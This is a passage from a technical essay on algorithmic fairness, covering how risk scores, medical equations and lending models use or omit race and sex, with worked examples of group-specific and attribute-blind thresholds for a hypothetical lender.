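Real risk scores show the same pattern as the court's. Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016) examined the PCRA, a risk score that omits sex, in 14,310 American federal offenders (summarised in Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*). The score strongly predicted new arrests for both men and women, but at any given score it overestimated women's probability of arrest. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports a similar result for COMPAS, a commercial score, in Broward County, Florida. Among people who scored seven out of ten, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men.

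The fix is easy if the law allows it, since the score already ranks women well and only needs a different conversion to probability. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant complained that a COMPAS assessment had taken his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the complaint because using sex made the assessment more accurate. The Los Angeles water department made a similar argument in *Manhart* and lost, but that case was about Title VII, while Loomis relied on his right to due process.

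### When the recorded outcome is biased

All these studies measure reoffending by arrests, which depend on the police as well as the offender. If officers are more likely to arrest a man than a woman for the same conduct, part of women's lower measured risk reflects policing rather than conduct, and a model that uses sex will reproduce that bias.

The objection is more serious for race. Suppose 40% of each of two equally large groups will reoffend, but the police arrest half of the offenders in group 0 and a quarter of those in group 1. The recorded rates are then 20% and 10%. An attribute-aware model learns these rates and passes the calibration test, because the test also uses arrests. A blind model predicts 15% for everyone. This is too low for everyone, but people with the same true risk get the same prediction. Using A therefore improves the prediction of arrests but makes the prediction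 of reoffending less fair.

One reply is that leaving A out seldom removes the distortion, because the number of previous arrests is usually among the features and reflects the same difference in policing. Another is that correcting the record requires A. An analyst who knew the two arrest rates could divide 20% by one half and 10% by one quarter and recover 40% for both groups. But nobody can learn those rates from arrest data alone, so the analyst needs other evidence, such as surveys of victims.

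A better outcome variable, where one exists, helps more than including or excluding A. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The model excluded race but predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Removing the resulting disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients picked from 17.7% to 46.5%.

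### Race and college admissions

In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that leaving race out of a model can hurt the people the omission is supposed to protect. A college might want students who will get good grades and also want to admit more Black students. However many it admits from each group, it should choose those likely to get the best grades, and the best predictions of grades use all the available information, including race. The college's concern for equity should affect how it uses the predictions, for instance through a different threshold for each group, but not the predictions themselves. In data on American students, Kleinberg and colleagues found that including race could improve both equity and efficiency.

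The gain depends on whether race changes the order of applicants *within* a group. Suppose test scores predict college grades less well for Black students, perhaps because fewer of them have had coaching. A pooled model overrates a Black applicant with high test scores and middling school grades relative to one with middling test scores and high school grades, and a race-aware model can put them in the right order. But if race only adds the same amount to every Black applicant's score, their order doesn't change, and a college with separate thresholds for each group would admit the same people using the blind score.

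With a single threshold, shifting one group's scores by a constant changes who is selected, and the shift can favor either group. Reid and O'Callaghan, in *Ignorance isn't bliss*, simulated a company where men were about two thirds of applicants and tended to have more experience. With gender as an input, the model was 77% accurate and women made up 27% of the people it selected. Without it, accuracy fell to 74% and the women's share to 17%. The model that used gender gave men lower scores than women with the same experience, because women tended to have less experience than equally suitable men. The simulation shows only that this can happen, since Reid and O'Callaghan chose the data, and they note that removing an attribute sometimes helps. In lending, if group 0 repaid less often than group 1 at the same level of savings, adding A would lower group 0's scores.

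Their model also learned from past hiring decisions, so "accurate" here means that its predictions match those the company's interviewers made. The same worry applies, less strongly, to college grades.

### Race in medicine

Medicine has debated whether to use race in predictions for longer than most fields, and the best-known case is the estimation of kidney function. Doctors estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The standard American equation of 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had filtered blood faster than other participants with the same creatinine level. A higher estimate indicates healthier kidneys, so a Black patient could need a higher creatinine level than a white patient of the same age and sex to qualify for a specialist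 or a place on the transplant list.

In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended dropping race. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared the old and new equations with direct measurements of filtration. These are the typical errors, in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size:

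| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race (2009) | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Creatinine, without race (2021) | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The race-free equation errs in opposite directions for the two groups, as the pooled score in the court did, and the difference between their errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5. On calibration alone, the change made the equation worse. But overestimates and underestimates have different consequences. An estimate that is too low gets a Black patient referred sooner, although it can also lead to a lower dose of a drug than she needs. American transplant authorities later recalculated waiting times, and by March 2024 more than 14,000 Black candidates had been credited with extra waiting time, about two years on average, the Associated Press reported.

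Critics of race adjustment object that race is a crude stand-in for whatever causes the difference. The categories are social and cover people of very different ancestry, and a patient with one Black parent gets either the whole correction or none. If the real cause is diet, poverty or poor care, a race term can also make a social problem look like a fixed trait. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, warn that race can become a "smoke screen" that excuses failing to address the causes.

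Defenders reply that a predictor doesn't have to be a cause, and that a crude variable may still help patients until someone measures a better one. For kidney function, a better one exists in cystatin C, a second blood marker. Inker and colleagues also tested equations that add cystatin C and leave out race. These were more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had smaller differences between racial groups. A patient who gets both blood tests loses little when race is left out, but many patients get only the creatinine test.

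Race can improve predictions for reasons unrelated to biology. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, analysed colorectal cancer among 77,836 American adults. A family history of cancer predicted the disease better in white than in Black participants, probably because the information about Black families was less complete. A recorded "no" is less reassuring when relatives may have had cancer that was never diagnosed. The race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk, and adding race put more of them into the high-risk group, who might then be offered screening.

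In lung-function testing, by contrast, race adds little to predictive accuracy. For decades, doctors compared a patient's breathing test with the average for her race. Because that average was lower for Black people, Black patients could be called healthy with lower results. Diao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, found that equations with and without race predicted symptoms, illness and death about equally well. The choice of equation still has large effects on who counts as ill. They estimated that the race-neutral equations could raise yearly disability payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion and cut those to white veterans by $0.5 billion. The old equations also have the bias-in-the-outcome problem, because they predicted the average lung function of each group rather than whether a person's lungs were damaged.

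In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much miscalibration hurts patients, using models for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Removing race from established models left the predictions badly miscalibrated across groups. Yet at least 95% of people would have received the same decision either way, and the rest had risks close to the threshold, where screening or treatment does only slightly more good than harm. The benefit of using race was therefore smaller than the calibration errors suggest. It could be larger when a resource is rationed, because ranking patients by risk then determines who goes without. Coots and colleagues treated the race-aware predictions as the true risks, which if anything biases the comparison towards using race.

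### A separate model for each group

Adding A as one more input may not be enough to capture the difference between groups. A linear model with the attribute computes a score such as

w·x + w₀a + b,

where w holds the weights on the features, w₀ is the weight on the attribute and b is a constant. Changing a raises or lowers everyone's score by w₀, but the weights on the other features stay the same. Haeri and Zweig, in *The Crucial Role of Sensitive Attributes in Fair Classification*, give an invented hiring example in which the suitable men stand out by their experience and the suitable women by their university grades. A single linear model without gender learns mainly from the men, who are the majority, and is right about 97% of men and 64% of women. Separate models, with their own weights, are right about everyone.

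Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, call such models "decoupled". They define the "cost of coupling" as the largest increase in error, over all conceivable populations, from using one model of a given type instead of one per group. For linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size, the cost is at least 25 percentage points, even if the single model receives A. The proof uses populations in which a feature that predicts success in one group predicts failure in the other, so this worst-case result gives little indication of how much error coupling usually adds.

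A more useful question in practice is when splitting will help. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, compare the best blind classifier with the best pair of separate ones, judging each by the group it serves worse. If L_a(h) is the loss of classifier h in group a, the benefit of splitting is

min_h max_a L_a(h) − max_a min_h L_a(h).

With unlimited data and no restriction on the type of model, this gain is never negative. It is largest when two groups have similar features but those features mean different things for each group. The imaginary court fits this description exactly, since equal shares of men and women have long records. The single score that works best for the worse-off group would be midway between the sexes, at 22.5% for short records and 47.5% for long ones, and would miss each group's true risk by 10 points on average. Separate scores for men and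 women would match the true risks exactly.

Splitting brings no benefit if the features mean the same thing in both groups, as they did for the lender. It also doesn't help if the two groups' features never overlap, because a flexible enough blind model can then tell from x alone which group a person belongs to and apply that group's rule. Lipton and colleagues' f̃, the blind rule that reproduces an attribute-aware one, is based on this reasoning.

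Wang and colleagues tested the theory on 40 public datasets. Splitting helped little where the two groups' best models were similar, and it helped a lot in the two datasets where the models differed and the features overlapped. Decision trees sometimes gained less from splitting than logistic regression, a simpler kind of model, as one would expect if flexible models can partly separate the groups without splitting. The sensitive attribute was the first yes-or-no feature in each dataset, not a real demographic one, and each group had at least 8,000 records.

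Few minority groups in real datasets have that many records, and with less data a separate model can easily do harm. It learns only from its own group's records, so a small group's model may fit chance patterns in the sample. In Wang and colleagues' bounds, the uncertainty grows roughly with √(D/n), where D measures the model's complexity and n is the number of records in the smaller group. With a hundredth of the records, the uncertainty is about ten times as large.

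Dwork and colleagues therefore let a small group borrow data. To train group k's model, they minimise

n_k L_k + θ n_₋k L_₋k,

where L_k is the average error on the group's own n_k records and L_₋k is the average error on the n_₋k records from everyone else. At θ = 0 the model uses only its own group's data, and at θ = 1 other people's records count in full. They choose θ for each group by checking predictions on records held back from training. In tests on more than 40 datasets, again with stand-ins for the sensitive attribute, borrowing improved the results on several. Without it, one shared model that received A often beat fully separate models.

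### Groups that lose when a model uses their attribute

Using personal attributes can make a model more accurate overall but less accurate for some of the people whose data it uses. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained models to detect sleep apnoea in 1,152 patients, with and without age and sex. Adding them reduced the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These increases represent only about three additional errors among the 123 older women and one or two among the 49 younger men, although the pattern also appeared in test data.

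Models usually correct for each attribute separately, which can make predictions wrong for one subgroup even while they improve for everyone else. For example, a model may add one correction for being female and another for being young, so a young woman gets both. If young women's real risk is lower than the sum implies, the model will overestimate it. Giving each combination of age and sex its own correction can solve the problem, but leaves fewer records for estimating each correction.

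The most common kind of medical risk model is a logistic regression with a separate term for each attribute. In four of six clinical datasets, including the attributes this way significantly raised the error rate for at least one group. The test used a 10% significance level and each dataset had four to six groups, so one or two of those results could be due to chance. In a study of 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, adding race and sex to a model predicting death lowered the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men.

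Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, propose two conditions to rule this out. Let R_a(h) be the error rate of model h for group a, h_a the model assigned to that group and h₀ a pooled model trained without the attribute. Then for all groups a and a′,

R_a(h_a) ≤ R_a(h₀) and R_a(h_a) ≤ R_a(h_a′).

The first, "rationality", means no group would do better with the pooled model. The second, "envy-freeness", means no group would do better with another group's model. When both hold, patients who want accurate predictions have no reason to hide or misstate their group.

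An example shows why they don't ask for equal accuracy instead. Group A has 604 people and group B has 600, and the same features predict opposite outcomes in the two groups. Separate models would have an error rate of 33% in each group. A pooled model fits group A, because it has four more people, and misclassifies 67% of group B. Forcing the pooled model to be equally accurate for both would give each group an error rate of 50%, which is fairer to B but worse for both groups than separate models.

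To meet the conditions with limited data, Ustun and colleagues split the population one attribute at a time, for example by sex and then by age among men only. They train a model for each branch and discard any arrangement that appears to harm a group in held-back data. On five datasets, covering income, rearrest, sleep apnoea and lung cancer, the method produced no detectable violations, while training a separate logistic regression for every group produced five. In the apnoea data, two models were enough for six groups, and accuracy rose by 30.8 points for the group that gained most. But the check treats a split as harmless until the data show otherwise, so it can miss harm to a group with few records. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) pursues the same conditions without access to sensitive attributes, using a method that forms its own groups and trains a classifier for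 each.

Both conditions are about group averages, so an individual can still be worse off. They also assume that people want accurate predictions. A patient usually does, since a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong treatment, but an applicant who is likely to default may prefer whichever model approves her loan.

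## Using the attribute to correct decisions between groups

The lender can already estimate each applicant's chance of repaying correctly from their savings, so better prediction can't close the 30-point gap. To narrow it, the lender has to refuse some applicants it would have accepted, or accept some it would have refused. If it knows each applicant's group, it can do this by post-processing, without retraining its model.

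### Adjusting a finished classifier

Hardt and colleagues designed the best-known method of this kind. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes it as a standard tool for equalising error rates. The method replaces the old classifier's decisions with those of a "derived predictor", which uses only the old output and A, and may randomise its decisions.

In the simplest case, the old classifier outputs yes or no. A derived predictor then consists of four probabilities: the chance of a yes for people in group 1 whom the old classifier accepted, the chance of a yes for people in group 1 whom it rejected, and the same two for group 0. Setting them to 1, 0, 1 and 0 keeps every old decision.

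We can see which error rates are achievable by plotting each group as a point, with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical. The lender's rule puts group 1 at (55%, 91%) and group 0 at (29%, 71%). Refusing everyone in a group would move it to (0%, 0%), and accepting everyone would move it to (100%, 100%). Reversing every old decision would put group 1 at (45%, 9%). By choosing randomly between the old rule and these three alternatives, the lender can move a group to any point in the quadrilateral whose corners are that group's four points. No derived predictor can reach a point outside it.

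Each group has its own quadrilateral. Equalized odds requires both groups to sit at the same point, so that point has to lie where the two quadrilaterals overlap. Equal opportunity is easier, because the two points only have to be at the same height. Finding the best choice is a linear program in the four probabilities:

minimise E[ℓ(Ỹ,Y)] subject to γ₀(Ỹ) = γ₁(Ỹ),

where Ỹ is the new decision, ℓ is the cost of each kind of mistake and γ_a(Ỹ) is group a's pair of error rates. Both the expected cost and the error rates are linear in the probabilities, so standard software solves the problem at once.

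In the solution, the lender keeps 86% of its acceptances in group 1, chosen at random, and refuses everyone else in that group. In group 0, it keeps all its acceptances and overturns 26% of its refusals. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 47% and a true positive rate of 78%, and accuracy falls from 74% to 68%.

### Using the score instead of the decision

The lender can do better than that by giving the derived predictor the score, because a yes or no doesn't distinguish high savers from middle savers. The predictor can then use a different threshold for each group. Each threshold gives a group one pair of error rates, and the pairs for all thresholds form the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

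Two groups' ROC curves usually differ, and a single threshold per group can satisfy equalized odds only where the curves cross. They may cross only at the endpoints, where the lender accepts everyone or no one. Hardt and colleagues therefore allow a random choice between two thresholds for a group. People above the higher threshold get a yes, people below the lower one get a no, and people in between get a yes with some fixed probability. This makes points below the curve reachable, so the lender can make decisions for the better-predicted group less accurate until its error rates match the other group's.

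The lender can leave group 0 where it is, at (29%, 71%), and bring group 1 down to that point. One way is to accept all of group 1's high savers, 16% of its middle savers and 14% of its low savers. Accuracy is then 70.9%. But in group 1 the lender now refuses 378 people with a 60% chance of repaying and lends to 42 with a 30% chance, just to make that group's error rates as bad as group 0's.

Equal opportunity doesn't need lotteries if scores vary continuously, since the lender can always find a point at the required height on each curve. Where scores take only a few values, as they do here, the lender may still have to draw lots among people exactly at a threshold. Randomised thresholds are also part of current practice. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) predicts which patients will stay in treatment for opioid addiction and adjusts the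 predictions with a tool called Threshold Optimizer, which can randomise between thresholds when fixed ones cannot meet the constraint.

Setting the thresholds requires only aggregate figures on scores, groups and outcomes, which an organisation could share without exposing individual records, but applying them requires A for every person at test time. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out that the original method assumes the true attribute is known for everyone. A lender that doesn't know an applicant's group doesn't know which threshold to use, and if it relies on self-reports, some applicants will have a reason to misreport their group.

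### What each criterion costs on real credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tested the competing rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for the best loan rates, 82% of people did not default. They imagined a lender that breaks even at that score, so that lending to one defaulter costs it as much as turning away 4.6 people who would not default.

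| Rule | How the lender sets the threshold | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | At each group's own break-even score | 100% |
| Race-blind | At one score for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | To accept the same share of non-defaulters in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | To accept the same shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters, partly by lot | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | To accept the same share of each group | 69.8% |

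The maximum-profit rule also uses race, but only to predict default, since people with the same score defaulted at somewhat different rates in different groups. Using race this way accounted for less than 1% of profit. Correction reduced profit much more, by an amount that depended heavily on the criterion. Equalized odds reduced it by more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white borrowers, and the lender had to give up that extra accuracy. Demographic parity overcorrected by Hardt and colleagues' measure. Among people who would not default, Black people had the hardest time getting a loan under the race-blind rule but an easier time than other groups under demographic parity.

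Hardt and colleagues argue that these costs create a useful incentive. When a score predicts badly for a small group, a profit-maximising lender has little reason to improve it, and the group's good borrowers lose out. Their criteria shift the loss to the lender, which can reduce it by collecting better data.

The percentages are illustrative. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account, which is far more common than default on a new loan (only about 2% at the same cut-off), because it shows the difference between their two criteria more clearly. The order of the rules can also change. For the 3,000 applicants, equalized odds lowers accuracy slightly more than demographic parity does.

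### The cheapest way to close a gap

Hardt and colleagues also proved that the best possible classifier under their criteria can be computed from only the ideal score η(x,a) and the group. For demographic parity, its exact form follows from a short argument about costs.

If a wrongful acceptance has weight c and a wrongful refusal has weight 1 − c, refusing a person has an expected loss of (1 − c)η and accepting her has an expected loss of c(1 − η). The benefit of accepting her is the difference, η − c. Without a fairness constraint, the lender accepts everyone with η > c. Changing a decision afterwards adds |η − c| to the expected loss, so changing decisions about people nearest the threshold adds the least.

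How much a change narrows the gap depends on the size of the group. Among N applicants, one decision in group a moves that group's acceptance rate by 1/(N·P(A=a)). The price of narrowing the gap is therefore proportional to

|η − c| × P(A=a).

A sensible lender starts with the cheapest changes. It refuses people in group 1 who are just above c, accepts people in group 0 who are just below it, and works outwards in both groups until the gap is small enough. If λ is the price at which it stops, it has changed every decision in group 1 with η less than λ/P(A=1) above c, and every decision in group 0 with η less than λ/P(A=0) below c. The result is one threshold per group:

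accept if η(x,a) > c + λν(a), where ν(1) = 1/P(A=1) and ν(0) = −1/P(A=0).

The same rule comes out of a constrained optimisation. The gap in acceptance rates equals E[ν(A)Ŷ], so the lender is maximising

E[(η − c)Ŷ] − λE[ν(A)Ŷ] = E[(η − c − λν(A))Ŷ],

and it does best by accepting exactly those people for whom the bracket is positive. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive the rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the 1930s about designing a statistical test that detects as much as possible for a given rate of false alarms. In both problems one wants as much as possible of one quantity while staying within a limit on another.

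The threshold shifts more for the smaller group. If group 0 made up a fifth of applicants, its threshold would move four times as far as group 1's. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) explains that small shifts preserve accuracy, and that changing a few decisions in a small group has a large effect on its rate.

### The lender's best corrections

For the lender, c is 1/2 and the groups are the same size, so every changed decision narrows the gap by the same amount. Refusing a middle saver adds 0.2 expected errors, because a loan is the right decision for 60% of middle savers and the wrong one for 40%. Accepting a low saver adds 0.4. The correction that adds the fewest expected errors is therefore to refuse middle savers in group 1.

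Exact parity requires all 450 of them. The rule then accepts 50% of each group, the expected errors rise from 780 to 870, and accuracy falls from 74% to 71%. Any λ between 0.05 and 0.1 produces this rule. At λ = 0.075, for example, the threshold is 0.65 for group 1 and 0.35 for group 0, and no low saver reaches either threshold.

If the lender instead allows a gap of 12 points, it has to refuse 270 of the 450, which gives acceptance rates of 62% and 50% and an accuracy of 72.2%. Now λ is 0.05 and the threshold for group 1 is 0.6, where all that group's middle savers fall, so the lender picks the 270 at random.

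Equal opportunity changes the formula slightly. Only people who would repay count towards the true positive rate, so a person's effect on the gap is proportional to her own η. The condition for acceptance becomes η > c + λην₁(a), or

accept if η(x,a) > c / (1 − λν₁(a)), where ν₁(1) = 1/P(A=1,Y=1) and ν₁(0) = −1/P(A=0,Y=1),

as long as the denominator is positive. This is again one threshold per group. The lender meets it by refusing about 357 of group 1's middle savers.

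In every row of the following table, the lender accepts 50% of group 0 and 71% of those in group 0 who would repay.

| Rule | Group 1 accepted | Of group 1's good borrowers, accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80% | 91% | 74.0% |
| Gap of at most 12 points | 62% | 76% | 72.2% |
| Equal opportunity | 56% | 71% | 71.6% |
| Demographic parity | 50% | 65% | 71.0% |
| Equalized odds | 58% | 71% | 70.9% |

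Demographic parity reverses the gap among good borrowers, as it did with the real credit scores.

None of these corrections gives an extra loan to anyone in group 0. They narrow the gap only by making group 1 worse off, which is known as levelling down. They take this form because low savers are further from the threshold than middle savers, but a lender with other aims could choose differently. It could raise group 0's acceptance rate to 80% by accepting 450 of its low savers, which would add 180 errors and reduce accuracy to 68%. If it wanted to keep making 1,950 loans, it would refuse 225 middle savers in group 1 and accept 225 low savers in group 0. Both groups would then have an acceptance rate of 65%, with an accuracy of 69.5%. If only the gap is constrained, the choice between these outcomes depends on what else the lender is trying to maximise.

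### Who can gain and who can lose

The thresholds preserve the ranking by η within each group. A enters the rule only through the threshold, so the lender never refuses one person and accepts another in the same group with a lower η. Demographic parity still permits the careless selection in one group that Hardt and colleagues objected to, but the best rule avoids it by selecting the people with the highest η from both groups.

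Second, as λ rises from zero, group 1's threshold goes up and group 0's comes down, so group 1's acceptance rate never rises and group 0's never falls. No one in group 0 loses a loan because of the correction, and no one in group 1 gains one. Attribute-blind corrections do not guarantee either of these outcomes.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple proof that group-specific thresholds are optimal under exact parity. Parity requires accepting the same share of each group, and for any given share, the best choice is to accept the highest-ranked members of each group. The paper extends the result to equal false positive rates and to constraints that allow a small gap.

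Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, proved a more general version. It covers decision-makers with almost any gains and losses, and fairness measures based on how well each group does on average, including measures that depend only on the worst-off group. Every rule that offers the best available trade-off sets a threshold for each group. The threshold is always a minimum when fairness is measured by acceptance rates, but for some other measures it can be a *maximum*, so that the best rule for a group accepts the people least likely to succeed. This can happen when accepted applicants are meant to succeed at the same rate in both groups. The lender's accepted borrowers repay 79% of the time in group 1 and 72% in group 0, and one way to lower the first figure is to turn away the safest applicants. Only some fairness criteria therefore preserve order within groups, and anyone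 who cares about that order should check before choosing a different criterion.

Zeng and colleagues also showed that each further point of parity reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. The lender loses a constant tenth of a point of accuracy for each point it takes off the gap, because all 450 middle savers are equally close to the threshold. With more varied scores, the first few points usually reduce accuracy only slightly, which is an argument for allowing a small gap.

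### Same savings, different answer

The main drawback is that an applicant can be rejected because of her group. Under exact parity, the lender gives a loan to a middle saver in group 0 but not to a middle saver in group 1 with the same savings, region and 60% chance of repaying. American law forbids such separate cut-offs by race or sex in hiring tests, and it bars lenders from considering either attribute.

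The thresholds also conflict with the similarity requirement of Dwork and colleagues, unless the measure of similarity takes group into account. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) examines this conflict for threshold methods. Lotteries conflict with the requirement in another way. With a gap of 12 points, the lender refuses 270 middle savers in group 1 and accepts 180 others with identical records, including group.

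Corbett-Davies and colleagues regard a single threshold as one important kind of equality, because it applies the same standard to everyone, and they estimated the effects of abandoning it in bail decisions. They used records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County and assumed that judges detain 30% of them. Detaining those with the highest predicted risk of violent crime would mean detaining 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Equal detention rates would require race-specific thresholds. About 17% of the people detained would then be low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released, and violent crime by released defendants would rise by an estimated 9%. Equalizing false positive rates instead would raise it by an estimated 7%.

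Adding race to the risk model did not make it more accurate, so in Broward County, as with the lender, race was useful only for correcting decisions between groups. The estimates use arrests to measure violent crime, so if police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, equalizing detention rates would increase violent crime by less than estimated.

It can also be hard to tell whether a correction treats people differently because of their group. Hardt and colleagues showed this with two imaginary worlds. In the first, the most accurate score is a measure of a person's individual record plus a bonus for belonging to one group, and equalized odds takes the attribute out of the decision by removing the bonus. In the second, the most accurate score is a person's wealth, which means the same thing in both groups, and equalized odds brings the attribute into the decision by subtracting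 an amount that depends on group. Groups, outcomes, original scores and corrected scores have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so an auditor who looks only at error rates can't tell the two worlds apart.

A lender could avoid some of these conflicts by referring some applicants to another process, such as a more careful review. In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) let a classifier do this with a probability that depends on a person's score and group. If the lender referred 450 of group 1's high savers and 450 of group 0's low savers, each group would have 300 high, 450 middle and 300 low savers left. A single threshold would then give the two groups equal acceptance rates and equal error rates among the remaining applicants.

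However, the other 900 are the easy cases. A reviewer who looked at their savings would probably accept the 450 high savers and refuse the 450 low savers, which would restore the original rates of 80% and 50%. Canetti and colleagues warn that fairness among the decided cases guarantees nothing about the process as a whole. Deferral helps if the second process uses information that the score leaves out.

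### Setting thresholds from limited data

The formulas assume that the lender knows η and the make-up of each group exactly. In practice the lender estimates both, and errors in the two estimates have different effects.

A poor score mainly reduces accuracy. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for losses of ordinary scale, the best equalized-odds rule derived from an estimated score R has an expected loss at most 2√2·d above the best possible. Here d compares the share of people above a threshold under R with the share under the ideal score, among people with the same group and outcome, and is the largest difference across all thresholds, groups and outcomes. If the score is nearly ideal, ignoring fairness in training and correcting afterwards adds little loss.

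If it isn't, building fairness into training can work better than post-processing. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, cite constructed examples by Woodworth and colleagues in which it does, and a 2024 study by Cruz and Hardt in which post-processing achieved better trade-offs on real data. The constructed examples prove that post-processing can fail, but the real data are better evidence of how often it does.

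Too few records, on the other hand, can leave the lender with a larger gap than it measured. Suppose the 3,000 applicants are a random sample, and the lender sets thresholds that give a gap of exactly 12 points among them. The true gap among future applicants is about as likely to be above 12 as below. The standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so a lender that wants to be 95% sure of staying under 12 would need to aim for a gap of roughly 9 points in the sample. If group 0 had only 100 people in the sample, the lender would need to aim for about 3.5.

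Hou and Zhang turned this precaution into a guarantee that holds for any population. To keep the true gap below α with high probability, their method keeps the gap in the data below α − ε, where the margin ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and n is the number of records in each group. This dependence on n is more useful than the constants in their formula, which are very loose. For a lender with 1,500 people per group, the formula gives a margin of well over 100 points, and Hou and Zhang say that they did not look for the tightest value. They also proved that if α is too small for the sample, every method that guarantees it will, for some populations, make many more errors than the ideal fair rule.

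Equal opportunity needs more data than demographic parity, because only people with a positive outcome count towards it. In lending, a bank also finds out whether an applicant would have repaid only if it gives them a loan, so it has the least information about the applicants it refused, some of whom a lower threshold would accept.

Dividing people by several attributes at once makes the groups even smaller. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which tests corrections to an early-warning system for students, adjusts for age, gender and residency status one at a time. Covering their combinations would have required exponentially more group-specific models, and the results for the smallest groups would have been less reliable.

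Changing the permitted gap takes little computation once the scores have been estimated. The algorithm in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) estimates the scores once, then computes the thresholds for whatever gap the user allows. If the uncorrected gap is already small enough, it leaves the decisions unchanged. A lender that moved from a 12-point limit to exact parity would have to recalculate two thresholds but could keep its model.

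## Training with the attribute and deciding without it

Suppose the lender knows which group its past borrowers belonged to, but may not use an applicant's group to decide. It can't set a separate cut-off for each group, but it can be stricter in the north, where 80% of group 1 live, and more lenient in the south. Every attribute-blind correction relies on features that are more common in one group than in the other, whether a developer picks them openly or a training procedure finds them.

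### The best blind rule

With A available, the best rule for demographic parity accepts a person if η(x,a) > c + λν(a), where ν(1) = 1/P(A=1) and ν(0) = −1/P(A=0). The term ν(a) measures how much accepting that person widens the gap between the groups' acceptance rates. A lender that can't see A doesn't know this for any one applicant, but it can work out the average for people with the same features:

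ν(x) = P(A=1|X=x)/P(A=1) − P(A=0|X=x)/P(A=0).

A blind decision depends only on X, so the gap E[ν(A)Ŷ] equals E[ν(X)Ŷ], and the rest of the argument goes through as before. The best blind rule is

accept if η(x) > c + λν(x).

c is still the threshold for a lender that cares only about errors, and λ is still the price, in expected errors, at which it stops buying a smaller gap.

ν(x) describes how typical the features are of each group. By Bayes' rule, P(A=1|X=x)/P(A=1) compares how common x is in group 1 with how common it is among all applicants. So ν(x) is positive for features that are more common in group 1, negative for features that are more common in group 0, and zero for features that are equally common in both. People with typical group 1 features face a higher threshold whether or not they belong to group 1.

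For a given λ, the blind threshold is an average of the two group-specific thresholds, weighted by the probability that a person with features x belongs to each group. The blind rule is identical to the attribute-aware rule if the features determine the group, and it needs no correction if they are independent of the group, since ν(x) is then zero everywhere.

Song and colleagues credit this form of the rule to several earlier papers, including Menon and Williamson's.

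### Parity for the lender without A

When the lender changes a decision, the loss per unit of gap narrowed is now |η(x) − c| / |ν(x)|. This ratio is smallest for close decisions about people whose features are strongly associated with one group, so those are the decisions the lender wants to change.

Middle savers in the north come first. Refusing one adds 0.2 expected errors, and 80% of them belong to group 1, which gives a price of 0.083. Refusing all 450 cuts the gap from 30 points to 12 and lowers accuracy from 74% to 71%. The next cheapest change is to accept low savers in the south, at a price of 0.122. Only 30% of them will repay, but ten out of eleven belong to group 0. Accepting all 660 would overshoot and leave group 0 ahead by 24 points, so the lender accepts a random third. λ is therefore about 0.122, which gives these thresholds:

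| Applicants | Number | Share in group 1 | ν(x) | Threshold | Chance of repaying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High savings, north | 660 | 91% | 1.64 | 0.70 | 0.9 | Accept |
| High savings, south | 390 | 38% | −0.46 | 0.44 | 0.9 | Accept |
| Middle savings, north | 450 | 80% | 1.20 | 0.65 | 0.6 | Refuse |
| Middle savings, south | 450 | 20% | −1.20 | 0.35 | 0.6 | Accept |
| Low savings, north | 390 | 62% | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.3 | Refuse |
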